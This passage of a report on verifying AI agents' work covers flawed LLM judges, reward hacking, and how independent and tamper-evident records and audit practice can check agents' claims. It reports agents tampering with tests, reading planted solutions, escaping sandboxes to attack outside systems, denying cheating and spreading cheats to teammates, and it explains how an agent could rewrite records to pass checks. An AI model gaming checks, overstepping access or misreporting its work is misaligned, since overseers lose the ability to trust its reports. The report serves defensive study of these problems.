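Newer judges still make many errors on customer-service conversations. Li gave four judges 1,240 of these conversations from an earlier version of the same benchmark. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% but rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, making each kind of error about a quarter of the time. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of failures rejected and the share of successes accepted, which puts the four judges between 0.57 and 0.74. These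 conversations also included honest failures, which should be easier to spot than false successes.

Better agents may offset some of the gain from better judges. Li also had three judges assess code patches from 35 agents. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half.

Checking claims individually may also explain why FaithDetector beat a plain prompt to the same model, but the team compared two whole procedures and did not isolate which part of FaithDetector helped. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when parts of a different verifier, Sauron, were removed. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria and checks each piece of evidence against its source before relying on it. Its F1 fell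 by 0.03 without that check and by 0.15 without access to the transcript. Sauron checks its own statements about the evidence, not the agent's claims, so this is only indirect evidence about FaithDetector, but it suggests that access to the right record matters more than the checking procedure.

A third possible explanation is that the two studies asked different questions. FaithDetector decides whether the transcript supports the report. The annotators who supplied the correct answers used the same transcripts and left out claims that the records could not settle, so every claim in the test had an answer in material FaithDetector could read. In the customer-service study, the correct answer came from the final state of a database that the judges never saw.

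Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a similar failure in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their judge called 99% of runs failures, and its AUROC was 0.433 even when calculated from the probabilities behind its verdicts. Counting the steps in each run scored 0.716. The reason they give is that a successful conversation can end with the same polite handover to a human as an unsuccessful one.

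Judging whether evidence supports a claim is not easy. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tested agents that operate graphical interfaces, human annotators and model judges rarely disagreed about whether a task had succeeded, but they disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported the agent's claims, especially when the evidence was visual.

The different question probably accounts for much of the gap, but it does not explain the low scores of the judges that received the task specification. They could have compared the required actions with the agent's tool calls, yet the best of them scored only 0.632. Weaker models or a poor checking method seem more likely to explain those scores. Running FaithDetector on the customer-service conversations, with and without the specification, would help distinguish between these explanations.

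### What a transcript cannot show

A transcript records what the tools returned to the agent, which can differ from what happened in the system. In the customer-records example, the copy command might return "10,000 rows copied" even though the database discarded 600 of them. A scheduled job might delete rows an hour after the agent finished. Another program, or a subagent with its own log, might change the table without leaving anything in the transcript. In each case, a judge that read every line correctly would still accept the report.

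Missing evidence can also lead a judge to reject successful work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* lists "invisible state change" among the reasons for such rejections, for example when an agent had deleted an item from a database but nothing on the screen showed it. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes an experiment with a data service in which a transcript judge wrongly rejected 20 of 56 runs.

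Sanayei and colleagues measured what happens when the transcript and the system disagree. They made 637 pairs of runs, each a correct run and a copy with a planted fault, and scored each judge by the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct ones. A judge that read the full transcript but not the final state scored 0.71 overall, but −0.20 on silent write failures, where the agent's action does not change the state. The negative score means it flagged correct runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron, which compares the transcript with the final state, scored 1.00 on the same faults. A third judge, which could consult both sources but did not systematically compare them, scored −0.10.

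## Reward hacking: passing the check without doing the task

Comparing a transcript with the final state exposes a write that never took effect, but it doesn't help if the check on that state accepts a wrong result. Reward hacking exploits such checks. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for models that settle on unintended solutions during reinforcement learning because those solutions earn a high reward. Researchers also apply it to agents that have finished training, which no longer receive rewards but still have to pass tests.

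An agent can hack a check by meeting a completion condition that is too weak or by changing the measurement. A completion condition is a machine-checkable statement, fixed before the work starts, that must hold for the task to count as done.

### Weak conditions and altered measurements

In one scenario from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by the company Gray Swan, an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A program that measured the cache's free space would have correctly shown an increase. A condition that requires only free space is too weak because it doesn't also require that the other team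 keep its files, which everyone involved would take for granted.

In the customer-records example, suppose the condition is that the new table contains 10,000 rows. An agent that had copied 9,400 records could meet it by adding 600 blank ones. It could also edit the test to require only 9,400 rows, and the test would then no longer measure what the company thinks it does.

These problems need different remedies. A stricter condition, such as requiring every old customer number to appear exactly once in the new table, would catch the blank rows. It would not catch an edited test, but making the test read-only would prevent the edit. An agent's permissions determine whether it can change a measurement.

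Many benchmarks also count an agent as cheating if it finds the answer instead of working it out, for example by opening a leaked solution. This exploits a weak condition too, since the tests check the finished code, not where it came from. Whether this matters depends on the task's purpose. A researcher measuring ability wants the agent to solve the problem itself, but a company with a broken program may be pleased that the agent found the official fix.

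Weak pass conditions are common in published tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which three models were told to look for shortcuts but could not see the verifier's code. They passed 409 of the tasks (22%) without solving them. A model judge decided which passes were hacks, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand. Because the models were told to cheat, the 22% measures how many tasks allow cheating, not how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

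### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave a mathematical model that covers both weak conditions and altered measurements. An agent moves between states by choosing actions. Each state s has a true reward R(s), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the state really is. The agent never sees this number. It sees an observed reward,

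R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C is the corruption function, which converts the true reward in each state into the number the agent receives. Where the measurement works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In a state where the agent has disabled the test, C_s might turn every reward into 1. The blank rows fit the model as well, since their true reward is low and their observed reward is high.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the model's measure of a policy is its regret. Regret is how much less true reward the policy gets than the best policy for the same world. Worst-case regret is the policy's largest regret across the worlds that the agent cannot rule out.

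Everitt and colleagues proved a no-free-lunch theorem. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, and that it learns about rewards only through the corrupted signal. Under these assumptions, every policy, however it learns, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

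Suppose a company wants each customer to appear exactly once in a new table. An agent can copy all 10,000 rows from the old table and leave the row-count test alone, or it can copy 9,400 rows and change the test to expect that number. The right choice depends on whether the old table contains 600 duplicates, which the agent does not know.

| | 10,000 rows, original test | 9,400 rows, edited test |
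|---|---|---|
| True reward if all 10,000 customers are different | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if 600 records are duplicates | 0 | 1 |
| Observed reward in both cases | 1 | 1 |

If the agent copies all 10,000 rows with probability p, its expected regret is 1 − p when the customers are all different and p when there are duplicates. Its worst-case regret is the larger of the two, which reaches its minimum of 1/2 when p is 1/2. A policy that always makes the same choice has a worst-case regret of 1, which is the highest possible and twice that of the best policy. Running the job a thousand times would not help, because the observed reward is 1 every time.

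The general proof works the same way. It pairs each world with another in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s), and uses a corruption function that makes the observed rewards identical in both. A policy that does well in one world then does badly in the other.

A real agent, or the people training it, could rule out many of these worlds. But Everitt and colleagues also showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can go badly wrong under milder assumptions. Even if only a few states have corrupted rewards, an agent that maximises observed reward may seek out those states because their observed rewards are the highest.

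Feedback about a state helps when it comes from outside that state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a state that corrupts the measurement also corrupts the only evidence of the problem. Everitt and colleagues studied a "decoupled" version in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. In the example, the sales department might keep its own customer list on a computer the agent has never touched. If that list contains 10,000 different customers, the edited test is wrong.

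One source is enough if the verifier knows it is sound. If the verifier knows only that at most q sources are corrupt, they need 2q + 1 sources for the same state, so that at least q + 1 agree on the true value. If one source may be corrupt, they need three. The guarantee fails if more than q sources are corrupt. If the agent can write to the database that holds all three records, for example, one action could corrupt them all.

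Researchers can test agents in worlds where they know both rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted small grid worlds from earlier safety research into text for language agents. They wanted a controlled setting because most known cases of reward hacking were discovered only after the fact, in large commercial systems.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

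*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to training with a supervisor. Normally, the agent takes an action and the supervisor rates it. If the action interferes with the rating, training reinforces the interference.

In decoupled approval, the agent's policy generates two actions independently. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training changes the probability of the rated action. The action carried out can still corrupt the rating, but on average this no longer benefits that action more than any other.

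Suppose the agent can either copy records or tamper with the rating form. The supervisor would rate copying 0.8 and tampering 0, but tampering makes the form record a 1 whatever the supervisor enters. In ordinary training, copying earns 0.8 and tampering earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper.

Now suppose the agent chooses each action half the time and the ratings are decoupled. When the supervisor rates copying, the form records 0.8 if the agent is copying and 1 if it is tampering, averaging 0.9. When the supervisor rates tampering, the form records 0 if the agent is copying and 1 if it is tampering, averaging 0.5. Training now favours copying. However, the gap between their average ratings has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.4, and an agent that always tampered would make every rating a 1, so it could not learn which action is better.

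Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where agents could interfere with the objects that carried their feedback. Standard training produced tampering, while the decoupled versions learned the intended task. The method is demanding because the supervisor has to judge an action the agent has not carried out, and the tampering must not favour one rated action over another. The argument would fail if an agent could program the form to record a 1 only for tampering. Decoupling also does not fix a weak condition. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that another team needs a file may approve of deleting it.

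### Why a final-state reward does not favour honest reports

Even when no one has tampered with a reward, it may not depend on whether the agent's report is true. In the audio-delivery task from *EnvOpt*, an agent that made a false claim earned the same full reward as an honest one. Another AI agent had written the verifier, which checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state, but not the transcript.

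If the reward depends only on the final state, two attempts that end in the same state earn the same reward, whatever the agent said along the way. *EnvOpt* trained its models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model attempts each task several times, in this case eight. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average attempts more likely. If all eight earn full reward, they all match the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. All the recorded attempts at the audio task earned full reward, as did those in the next batch.

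When a group has mixed results, GRPO can reinforce a false claim, because it raises the probability of everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt, including a false statement made before the task succeeded. When the delivery never happens, an honest admission and a false claim both earn zero, so the agent loses nothing by making the false claim. The reward would favour honesty only if it also depended on the report, for example by deducting points when the report contradicts a state source.

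*EnvOpt* also describes attempts to make verifiers for other tasks better match what the task intended. In one task, an agent had to archive certain files before deleting the originals. The first verifier accepted a run that created an extra archive, which the task prohibited. The revised version compares the complete final file system with the expected one and also checks the action history to catch an agent that deletes a file before archiving it.

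The check for a booking task needed two revisions. At first, an agent could pass by guessing which booking the user wanted to cancel. The first revision prevented this false pass by requiring the agent to ask for clarification, but it accepted only messages with a question mark, so it would have wrongly rejected "Please tell me which booking you mean." Another review caught the error, and the second revision removed the punctuation rule.

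Some of the gap between passing a check and doing the task comes from incomplete instructions. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, points out that people often cannot state everything they want until they see a result that lacks it. The team also found coding tasks whose tests required details the instructions never mentioned, such as a spelling mistake in the original program's output.

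### Shortcuts during training

The Qwen Team used an automated review to classify suspicious behaviour in a model's attempts at coding tasks. The team had already removed later commits, which might contain the fix, from the repositories' histories and had disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. The model passed 60.0% of its attempts overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
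|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

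Only the two kinds of tampering change the measurement. The rest exploit a pass condition that doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its code. Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, which suggests that the team's precautions had removed much of its benefit. But the model may have tampered mainly on tasks it was already failing, so the lower pass rate doesn't prove that tampering was useless. Retrieving a solution had the strongest positive association with passing. The team thinks that preparing the environment in advance cannot eliminate this behaviour, because it depends on where the agent chooses to look.

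### How often agents cheat on tests

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) detects reward hacking by monitoring files that an agent could use to cheat. Each of its 89 command-line tasks includes an added folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, and a monitor records every access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, producing 2,225 transcripts.

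With no extra instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened a planted file in 34.5% of its runs. The rate fell to 15.9% when the prompt included a general warning about a possible vulnerability and an instruction not to use it, to 5.7% when the prompt mentioned an information leak, and to zero when the prompt prohibited opening solution or test files. The other agents also opened planted files less often as the instructions became more specific, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% with the general warning. Gemini still opened a planted file in 16.3% of runs when the prompt prohibited reading the folder that contained it.

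The researchers regard the general warning as the most realistic case, because a company can tell an agent not to cheat but usually can't name a loophole it hasn't found. The rates without any warning are harder to interpret. The folder held a note that the researchers describe as a sign to stay out, but its text only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The monitor counted this as a hack, which was correct under its rule, but the report would not have misled the user.

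Prohibitions can have gaps, just as completion conditions can. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. After running two scripts from the folder, it reasoned that the instruction did not rule out running them.

The monitor detects only the planted hacks, so the rates are lower bounds on all reward hacking. They also don't carry over to other benchmarks, so a model evidently has no single rate of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by writing special cases for them, four of the same models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, they hacked at most 2%. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Roth and colleagues' benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench.

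Agents also look for answers that are not there. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen programming problems in an environment designed to keep the answer from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems, by searching the repository's history and then the rest of the file system. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That would explain the futile searches, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

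The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar persistence in July 2026. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and none had been prompted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of models at five. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action that achieves the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the test.

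When a configuration error made one test impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. In the same month, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents on another cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

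AISI then asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some denials may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules, since models often acknowledged the action but called it permissible. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI used a model to find the attempts in transcripts and expects that the model missed some. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and knows of no successful cheat that has inflated them.

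Without that kind of review, cheating can distort a score badly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating.

### Gray Swan's tracker in December 2026

Some current models cheat much less often, at least in the scenarios Gray Swan uses. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists 20 models, including those in the table. The figures for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's page, and the rest come from Faisal.

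| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among models with similar scores could easily change with a different set of scenarios.

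Repeating a scenario makes the estimate for that scenario more precise but adds no new kinds of temptation. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. A company might safely use the first agent for most jobs and avoid it for one, but it would need to check the second on every job. The average alone does not distinguish the two agents, but Gray Swan's published results for each environment might.

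An agent with a low score may also have weaknesses that the scenarios do not cover. Suppose 5% of a company's tasks contain a loophole that its agent would exploit. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the company's tasks, there would be about a 28% chance (0.95^25) that none of them contained such a loophole. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and set them in 11 environments, so they are not a random sample of any company's work.

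Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes a low score more credible. Faisal reports that it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. A written conflict-of-interest policy covers the arrangement.

### Does capability raise the rate?

Some of the most striking cases come from very capable models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. The survey also describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. These cases do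 not show how weaker models would have behaved on the same tasks.

In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to hack tasks where cheating did little harm, then tested them on tasks where it did serious harm. Successful hacking on the serious tasks rose from 28% to 78%, and the effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. This supports the idea that more capable models learn a habit of cheating more thoroughly, though the evidence comes from two related models and a set of artificial tasks with a similar structure.

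Across many models, AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempted cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. In Gray Swan's tracker, some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10 points lower than its predecessor, Opus 5. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods substantially influence cheating, and the differences between developers in Gray Swan's results are consistent with that conclusion.

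Task difficulty complicates all of these comparisons. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on tasks that took models longer to solve, and Gui's models attempted hacks mostly on the hardest problems. Fewer tasks in a fixed benchmark are hard for a stronger model, so its hacking rate could fall even if it cheats just as readily when it gets stuck. In use, people will probably give it harder tasks. Measuring the effect of capability alone would require tasks that are about equally hard for each model.

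AISI warns that even if more capable models cheat no more often, they may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### Does training turn every record into a target?

If developers train agents on a record, the agents may learn to produce that record in the easiest way available, and it will stop being good evidence of the work. The Qwen Team goes further and regards reward hacking as inevitable when a model trains for long enough against an imperfect measure. It concludes that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve.

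The team's own training offers some support. When the team rewarded web pages according to their source code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not have this weakness. For ordinary coding tasks, the team added a monitor that reads the whole transcript and penalises suspicious access to information, such as opening the original fix. Reviewers had to keep updating the monitor's list of suspicious patterns during training because the model might find new shortcuts.

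Across three benchmarks, this monitoring reduced the share of attempts that passed with a suspicious shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The ordinary pass rate, which counts both, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that took suspicious shortcuts more often.

However, the monitor also supplied the measurements, so a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts from the monitor would have produced similar numbers. The rise in unflagged passes suggests that the model learned to solve more problems properly, but only a separate check on the same attempts could show how much of the improvement was real.

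Whether a record stays reliable under training depends on whether the agent can change it with less effort than doing the work. Suppose a verifier compares every field in the new customer table with the old one, and the agent can write only to the new table. The easiest way to pass is probably to copy the records correctly, so training should mostly teach the agent to do that. The agent might still learn to neglect whatever the comparison leaves out, such as whether the copying slows down the live database. The Qwen Team's conclusion is therefore more convincing for open-ended work, like designing a web page, than for a narrow task whose result somebody can specify almost completely.

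The objection is also mainly about training. A company that buys a finished agent and compares its claims with a usage meter is not training the agent on that meter. The company can still create a milder version of the problem if it lets the agent retry until the check passes, because an attempt that exploits a weakness in the check also ends the loop. Instructions against cheating can also redirect it. When Kouremetis gave models increasingly strict prompts against cheating, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

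Agents can learn to cheat from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, the figure was 94%. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. A company whose agents share notes may therefore need to remove a rejected cheat from the notes as well as refuse the work.

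Developers can protect some records by keeping them out of training. They might reward an agent for passing its tests and use a comparison of the two customer tables only to audit a sample of the results. Manipulating the comparison would then earn the agent no reward. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly use the audit to choose between versions of the agent, because that selects for whatever passes the audit.

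## What makes evidence independent of the agent

A record is independent of an agent if the agent can affect what it shows only by doing the work or failing to do it. A comparison of the old and new customer tables is nearly independent if the agent can write only to the new one. The agent's progress file is not independent, because the agent can write "customer records copied" in it at any time.

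### Five questions about a record

Most records fall somewhere between these two, and five questions help to place them.

| Question | The agent's progress file | A table comparison run by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The agent | A script that belongs to the company |
| Who can alter or delete it? | The agent | Anyone who can edit the script, its output or either table |
| Who chose the completion condition? | The agent, by deciding what counts as "copied" | The company, before the job started |
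| Who selects what the verifier sees? | The agent | The company |
| When does the verifier read it? | Whenever the next session opens it | After the agent has finished and lost its access |

Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that researchers who use the common logging tools decide what to log and which runs to share, and can edit the logs before sharing them. An agent that runs tests and also writes the log of the results has the same control. Keita and Homan want an outside service to produce a signed record of each experiment and to keep the signing key, since an author who held the key could sign anything.

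An agent can alter a record indirectly by changing anything the record depends on. In the customer-records example, the agent has credentials for the whole database, so it could make the comparison pass by deleting the 600 uncopied customers from the old table. The script would still run correctly, but it would find no difference. To prevent this, the company could save a copy of the old table before the job starts, in a place the agent cannot reach.

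A record that the agent cannot alter is still weak evidence if the agent decided what to check, as Kimi K3 did when it compared the wrong video frames. In *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the condition for completion in an editable contract, which lists the values the agent must establish and the facts it must leave alone. If the task is to postpone a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. The task counts as done only if the observed state satisfies both lists. Such a contract could have protected the other team's file in Gray Swan's build-cache scenario. On a benchmark of 36 tasks, agents with contracts met such conditions better than agents that worked from a procedure, but they used more computing resources.

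Selective reporting can mislead even when every record is genuine. Suppose a test passes broken code 5% of the time. An agent that runs it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.95^20), which it can then submit alone. Keita and Homan address this by registering every run with the outside service, including failed and interrupted ones, so that the final record shows how many runs took place. Their system still cannot detect runs that an author makes entirely outside it.

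Timing matters because the new table can change. A verifier that reads it too early may miss later deletions, and one that reads it too late may attribute someone else's edit to the agent. The verifier may also need a reading from before the work, because if an earlier attempt had already filled the table, an agent could do nothing and still meet the condition. That would be a problem if the agent was supposed to replace the rows with corrected ones, but not if the company only wanted the rows to be there. The verifier in *Task-State Governance* therefore takes fresh screenshots and looks for evidence that the agent made the change. It does not share the agent's reasoning or prompts. It can check only what the screen displays, so it would miss a change with no visible effect.

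### Independent, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and accurate

A record can have any one of these properties and lack another, though people often use the words for them interchangeably.

| Property | Meaning | A record that has it | What that record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agent can affect it only through the work | The sales department's own customer list, which nobody has updated for months | Accuracy |
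| Tamper-resistant | The agent would find it hard to change | A write-once log in which the agent has entered "10,000 records copied" | Independence |
| Tamper-evident | A change would be detectable | A signed file in a folder the agent can write to | Tamper resistance |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | A correct row count in an ordinary text file | Tamper evidence |

The write-once log is probably the most misleading of these, because it does prevent changes, but only to the agent's own claim. If the agent edits the signed file, the signature no longer matches, but if the agent deletes the file, only someone who was expecting it will notice.

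How well a record resists alteration also depends on who is trying to alter it. A log that the agent cannot change may be easy for a database administrator to change, which matters if the agent can obtain the administrator's password.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but the record may still be inaccurate. Keita and Homan's mathematical guarantee is that the chance of someone passing off a false record is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of defeating the hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of the data. Both of those chances are practically zero. But "false" here means different from what the observing program recorded. A compromised operating system could give that program forged readings, and the service would then sign them.

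When a record is wrong, it can be hard to tell an honest fault from tampering. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) tests a method for attributing unusual sensor readings to a real change in what is being measured, a faulty instrument, or data corrupted on its way to the reader. On synthetic data, the method detected 96.3% of the planted events and attributed 91.2% of those to the right cause. With events planted in real background noise, those figures fell to 80.8% and 84.5%, and false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour. The method wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 real changes it detected to the instrument. Its attributions to the data path were much more reliable, with 98.6% correct. An agent that made its forgeries look like ordinary readings would presumably be harder to catch than these planted faults.

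### Where the idea comes from

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the threat from a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs that subverted the operating system from inside. An agent with valid credentials has the same opportunity, whether or not it is malicious.

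The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson treats any program exempted from the system's checks as part of the security mechanism and holds it to the same standards. Suppose a company protects its audit log from the agent but lets a backup script overwrite it. If the agent can edit the script, it can use the script to change the log.

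The size requirement ruled out the commercial systems of the time. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check completely. A script that compares two tables could meet the requirement, but a large language model acting as a judge could not, because nobody can test one completely. Anderson also warned that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown. Likewise, if a company asks an agent to falsify a record and the agent fails, the company still does not know whether the record is secure.

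A reference monitor controls who may write to a record, but an authorised user can still write something false. David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) addresses this problem by drawing on ordinary business practice. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, each of which logs what it does, and other procedures check that the data are valid. The model also requires separation of duty. If one employee can order goods, record their arrival and approve the payment, that employee can pay a fictitious supplier and the books will still balance. If different people do these jobs, they would have to collude to commit this fraud. By the same reasoning, an agent that copies the customer records should not also write the script that compares the tables.

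Financial auditors have to judge evidence from the company they are auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets out how to do this in *AS 1105*. In general, evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company and when auditors obtain it directly. Questioning the company's staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion about a control. Watching a process shows only what happened at that moment, and people may behave differently when an auditor is watching.

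These principles also apply to agents. The agent's closing message corresponds to the staff's answers, and a bill that the company downloads from the cloud provider corresponds to outside evidence. A copy of the bill that the agent downloads and attaches to its report falls in between. A newer paragraph of the standard covers the equivalent case in auditing, where a company gives auditors electronic information that it received from someone else. The auditors must find out how the company received and handled the information. They must also test either whether the company changed it or the controls over how the company handled it. According to PCAOB (2025), the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

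### When the outside confirmation is forged

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the account documents were false.

A bank's letter is outside evidence only if the bank wrote it. An auditor who receives the letter through the company, or calls a phone number the company supplied, is still relying on the company. The same problem arises if a verifier reads cloud usage from an address in a settings file that the agent can edit, because the agent could direct it to a page of invented figures. The company using the agent would do better to set the address itself, connect with credentials the agent does not hold, and confirm that it has reached the real provider.

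### How much a check is worth

A calculation shows how much difference independence makes. Suppose that agents complete 70% of a company's tasks. They always claim success when they have completed a task, and they claim it 80% of the time when they have not. (Claude Opus 5.5's rate on the robot tasks was about the same.)

Out of 1,000 tasks, the agents complete 700 and claim success on all 700. They also claim success on 240 of the 300 they fail. A claim of success is therefore true in 700 of 940 cases, or 74.5%, so hearing one raises the company's confidence that a task was completed by less than five percentage points.

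Now the company adds a check that passes 98% of completed tasks and 5% of failed ones. Assume that these rates are the same whether or not the agent has claimed success. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is done, given both a claim and a pass, is

(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05) = 98.3%.

Finally, suppose the check would catch 95% of failures, but the agent can rewrite the record in half of those cases. The false-pass rate then rises from 5% to 5% + 47.5% = 52.5%.

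| What the company knows | Completed tasks | Failed tasks | Probability that the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |
| The agent claims success | 700 | 240 | 74.5% |
| The agent claims success and the check passes | 686 | 12 | 98.3% |
| The same, but the agent can rewrite the record in half of those failures | 686 | 126 | 84.5% |

The company now accepts 126 failed tasks instead of 12, although the check works as well as before. Even a check that made no errors of its own would raise the probability only to 85.4% if the agent still rewrote the record in half of the failures. Taking away the agent's write access would restore the probability to 98.3%.

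Half is a high rate of tampering, and the company's agent may tamper less often. If it rewrote the record in only one in ten of those failures, the probability would still fall to 95.2%, and the company would accept about 35 failed tasks instead of 12.

A failed check remains informative in every version of the example. If the agent claims success and the check fails, the probability that the task is done is 5.8% without tampering and 10.9% when the agent rewrites half of the records. An agent that wants to appear successful has no reason to forge a failure. A company can therefore act on a failed check even if it would not trust a passed check from the same record.

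### Two records from one source

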